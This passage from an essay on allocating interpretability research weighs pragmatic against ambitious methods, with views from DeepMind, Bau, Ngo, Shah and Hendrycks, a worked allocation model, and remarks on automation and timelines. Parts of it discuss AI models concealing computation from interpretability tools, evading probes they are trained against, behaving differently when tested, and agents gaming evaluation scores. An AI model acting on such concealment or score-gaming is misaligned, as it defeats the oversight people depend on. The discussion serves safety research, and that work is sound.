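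Both reasons are plausible, but neither has much evidence. If developers train against a circuit, it too becomes a signal that the model could learn to evade, and current explanations leave out part of the computation, where a model could hide something. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that superposition and errors in existing tools rule out very confident conclusions even if models can't deliberately obscure their thoughts. It also argues that these problems are no easier to solve than those of black-box testing, and recommends keeping interpretability as one of several safeguards.

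Researchers could test the concealment argument directly. A commenter under DeepMind's post expects prefill attacks to stop working once models are capable enough to look out for them, and suggests training a model organism to know about such attacks. Researchers could then see whether white-box methods work better on that model. Someone replied that model organisms suit a narrow prediction like this one, but that a real model with the same problem would be better. A funder would learn more from such experiments than from further comparisons on models that aren't trying to hide anything.

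### Curiosity and breakthroughs

Bau defends curiosity with an example from the history of glass. By 1600 the craftsmen of Murano, near Venice, were grinding fine glass into spectacles, and in 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on the spyglass. Galileo heard about it in Venice the next year and built his own, then ground Murano lenses to raise the magnification from three-fold to twenty-fold. He showed the senators ships fifty miles out at sea, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky out of curiosity and saw moons orbiting Jupiter. Bau wants interpretability researchers to leave room for the same curiosity, because AI gives them a chance to study what thinking is.

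A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, because he had worked for years on the deepest scientific questions of his time and studied the sky in the hope of learning about them. Bau agreed and revised a paragraph of the essay to say more about Galileo's interest in whether the Earth orbits the Sun. The corrected story is closer to the purposeful exploration that DeepMind's team recommends, although Galileo would have struggled to name a practical benefit. It also shows that practical work can make discoveries possible, since he depended on lenses from the spectacle trade.

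Bau considers the most important kind of interpretability to be work that helps people learn from AI systems, such as teaching human experts ideas that a model discovered. He ranks this above pure science. A funder who shares this aim would judge methods by how much they help people understand, so even a probe that detects deception perfectly could score close to zero if it taught them little.

In a comment on DeepMind's post, AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to planning research by its expected impact at all. He argued that important scientific contributions often come from open-ended curiosity, and that it is nearly impossible to predict how the greatest breakthroughs will help. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. Someone who considers only plans that should succeed within ten years would have rejected such work.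 Ngo added that much of the AI safety community seemed to have given up on solving the problem.

Rohin Shah, who leads AI safety research at Google DeepMind, replied that many people believe modest measures can substantially reduce the risk. He thinks the vast majority of progress in the world comes from such measures, so anyone who expects them to be enough should generally favour them.

Ngo then clarified that he had combined two complaints. The first was that some work mainly aims to persuade politicians and company leaders, and no longer tries to make models safer. The second was that other work does try to make models safer, but as engineering rather than science. He wants more research that could reveal something fundamental about intelligence and whose success people could recognise in advance. He thinks ambitious interpretability attempted this, while pragmatic interpretability is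 engineering and may drift towards persuasion. For example, stopping models from behaving differently in tests could help researchers fix them, or it could just provide better evidence of danger. Shah pointed out that "engineering" in this sense includes much of what most people call science.

Ngo and Shah disagree about whether many partial measures add up to a reliable reduction in risk. Ngo doubts it, and thinks that relying on engineering means relying on luck. Interpretability is one of only two parts of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. Shah expects engineering work to help substantially on average, though he accepts that any group's work could backfire. He was surprised that Ngo puts the chance of catastrophe below 50%. Shah reasoned that if the outcome is still open, many things should improve it, and engineering should be able to supply some of them.

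Another commenter warned that curiosity is not automatically safe, because it also drove much of the AI progress that created the problem. Ngo answered that AI researchers had originally tried to understand cognition, but put this aim on hold when they turned to large-scale deep learning and pursued scores that were easier to measure.

Newton and Galileo, like the once-unfashionable fields on Potts's list, were chosen as examples after their success was known, so they don't show how often curiosity leads to success or which curious people a funder should support. Ngo's objection to impact estimates is still serious, because those estimates are least reliable for the projects that could matter most. A funder could respond by setting aside part of the budget for work that has no impact plan, and DeepMind's team already accepts that some of the field should work this way.

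### Hendrycks's case against mechanistic work

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain behaviour from a network's neurons and circuits, was a poor research direction from the start. In their AI Frontiers essay, he and Laura Hiscott describe neural networks as complex systems, like brains or the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking every molecule. They argue that a short explanation of a network would have to leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

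Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite problems with earlier methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the network's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but responded to quite different kinds when researchers switched to another dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one skill in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent" and recommend scaling it down, but not stopping it, and planning as if it will fail.

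Potts and Goodfire both reply by comparing interpretability to biology. Biologists have learned a great deal about complex systems from imperfect measurements, whereas AI researchers can record every number in a network and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Ho adds that interpretability is still a young field. Potts lists practical results, including better network designs that came from the discovery of induction heads. These replies show that understanding some parts of a network is possible and useful, but they don't answer the objection about rare cases, which applies to any explanation short enough for a person to read.

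The May 2025 verdict now looks too harsh. Anthropic has since used SAE latents to help identify Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests, and natural language autoencoders to help trace a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 to its training data. However, neither result required a near-complete account of the model.

Hendrycks's alternative, representation engineering, finds patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change behaviour. Probes and steering vectors do much the same thing, so he and DeepMind's team recommend similar methods. They disagree about what to expect from reverse-engineering, which DeepMind's team still considers one of several approaches that might work.

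### A worked example

Much of this disagreement is about a few quantities that nobody knows. An example with invented numbers can show how much each of them matters. Suppose 100 researchers have to divide themselves between a simple programme and an ambitious one, and that a programme with $n$ researchers succeeds within $T$ years with probability

$$P = p\left(1 - e^{-nT/k}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the goal is attainable, and $k$ is the number of researcher-years a programme needs to have a 63% chance of reaching it, if it is attainable.

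| | Chance goal is attainable ($p$) | Work needed ($k$) | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple programme | 0.9 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Ambitious programme | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

With ten years and 50 researchers each, the simple programme has a 57% chance of success and the ambitious one about 4%. Multiplying by the payoffs gives expected values of 569 and 393. The best split is the one at which an extra researcher would add the same expected value to either programme, and it changes with the assumptions:

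| Assumptions | Simple | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years, as above | 53 | 47 |
| Ambitious programme has twice the chance or twice the payoff | 30 | 70 |
| Three years instead of ten | 99 | 1 |
| Three years, but all research goes five times as fast | 46 | 54 |

A programme that will probably fail can therefore deserve almost half the researchers. The payoff matters as much as the chance of success, and people disagree about it at least as widely. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* raises the possibility that ambitious work could produce guarantees, such as certainty that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and the question of whether pragmatic work can do more than strengthen existing safety strategies. Someone who expects such guarantees from ambitious work would assign it a large payoff. The concealment argument is instead a reason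 to assign the simple programme a lower payoff, and halving that payoff also gives a split of 30 to 70.

Which programme the next researcher should join depends on how many people each already has. Under the ten-year assumptions, if 80 people are in the ambitious programme and 20 in the simple one, a newcomer adds about 12 units of expected value to the simple programme or 4.5 to the ambitious one. If the numbers are reversed, the newcomer adds 3.6 to the simple programme or 8.1 to the ambitious one. The best split is 53 to 47 in both cases, so the newcomer should join whichever programme is short of people. DeepMind's claim about the marginal researcher depends on how many people work in each programme, which the team admits it is unsure of.

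The formula treats every year of work as equally likely to bring success, but complete reverse-engineering may require several discoveries in sequence, which would make a short deadline even harder to meet. It also gives each programme a single payoff, although researchers keep finding new problems for simple methods and can benefit from partial progress on ambitious ones.

### Automation and short timelines

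AI systems that do interpretability research could reduce the human labour that complex methods require. The months researchers spent studying Chinchilla would be a weaker objection to these methods if software could do the same work overnight. One commenter on Gao's post, who favours ambitious work, thinks AI may be able to do much of it. The commenter would call an approach promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of AI labour.

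AI agents already carry out some investigations, and DeepMind's team counts this among the field's real achievements. Ho reports that Goodfire uses increasingly capable agents for its research and finds the results promising, but he gives no figures. More detailed evidence comes mostly from simple methods. Karvonen and colleagues' agents worked by editing prompts, and the investigator in AuditBench did best with black-box tools. Agents that used natural language autoencoders to investigate the model from Marks's auditing game are an encouraging exception.

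Automation should therefore help both simple and ambitious methods, and which gains more will depend partly on how easily software can check the results. An agent can propose thousands of circuits and score each one by causal scrubbing without anyone reading them. Software can also run ARC's test by comparing an estimate calculated from a network's weights with the network's measured accuracy. But agents will exploit flaws in a score much faster than people do. A search over thousands of circuits is likely to find some that score well only because their mistakes cancel. A team that plans to automate this work needs to have strict tests in place before adding more agents.

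Short timelines, however, weaken the case for ambitious methods. DeepMind's team gives substantial weight to AGI arriving within two to five years of December 2025. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raises the possibility that interpretability could succeed before models become overwhelmingly powerful. According to AI Frontiers, he was optimistic about achieving an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. If both estimates are right, AGI could easily arrive before the tools do.

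In the worked example, cutting the time available from ten years to three moves nearly everyone to the simple programme. Making research five times as fast more than reverses this, because the formula treats three years at that speed as fifteen years. Real research doesn't speed up so evenly, because training runs still take time and people still have to decide what to trust. Someone who expects AGI soon might still support ambitious work if they expect AI to do most of it. In the meantime, they would work on metrics, datasets and small test cases that AI agents could use.

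The deadline may not be fixed either. One commenter under DeepMind's post argued that if there is too little time for the necessary research, some researchers should move into policy and activism to gain more. That would take people away from both programmes.

### How effort is divided now

Ho's best guess in 2025 was that fewer than 150 people worldwide worked on interpretability full time. The figure depends on who counts as an interpretability researcher, since someone who builds probes for a company's safety team might not call themselves one. Published work gives a better idea of what the main organisations are doing, though not of how much they devote to each part.

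Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved furthest towards simple methods. It has lowered the priority of SAE research and helped develop probes for Gemini. Its members still work on whatever they think will help most with safety, and the team's remit now includes reading a model's reasoning and other black-box work.

Anthropic supports a wider range of methods. Its researchers use linear probes to screen live traffic and steering vectors to audit new models. They have also developed attribution graphs and natural language autoencoders, which both take a lot of computing power to set up. The group under Jack Lindsey that steered Sonnet 4.5 had five members in late 2025.

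OpenAI's interpretability researchers have published the work on weight-sparse transformers, the clearest investment in ambitious reverse-engineering by a large company. Gao says his essay expresses his own opinion, not necessarily his team's. Outside the large companies, ARC studies very small networks, hoping to understand them completely, and other researchers are developing singular learning theory. Goodfire does both practical and ambitious work, selling classifiers to companies while developing new ways to break a network's weights into parts.

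A commenter under Gao's post welcomed the difference between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, provided both keep publishing. This division of labour is fragile because the field is so small. If Ho's estimate is roughly right, ten people changing direction would be about 7% of the world's full-time interpretability researchers.
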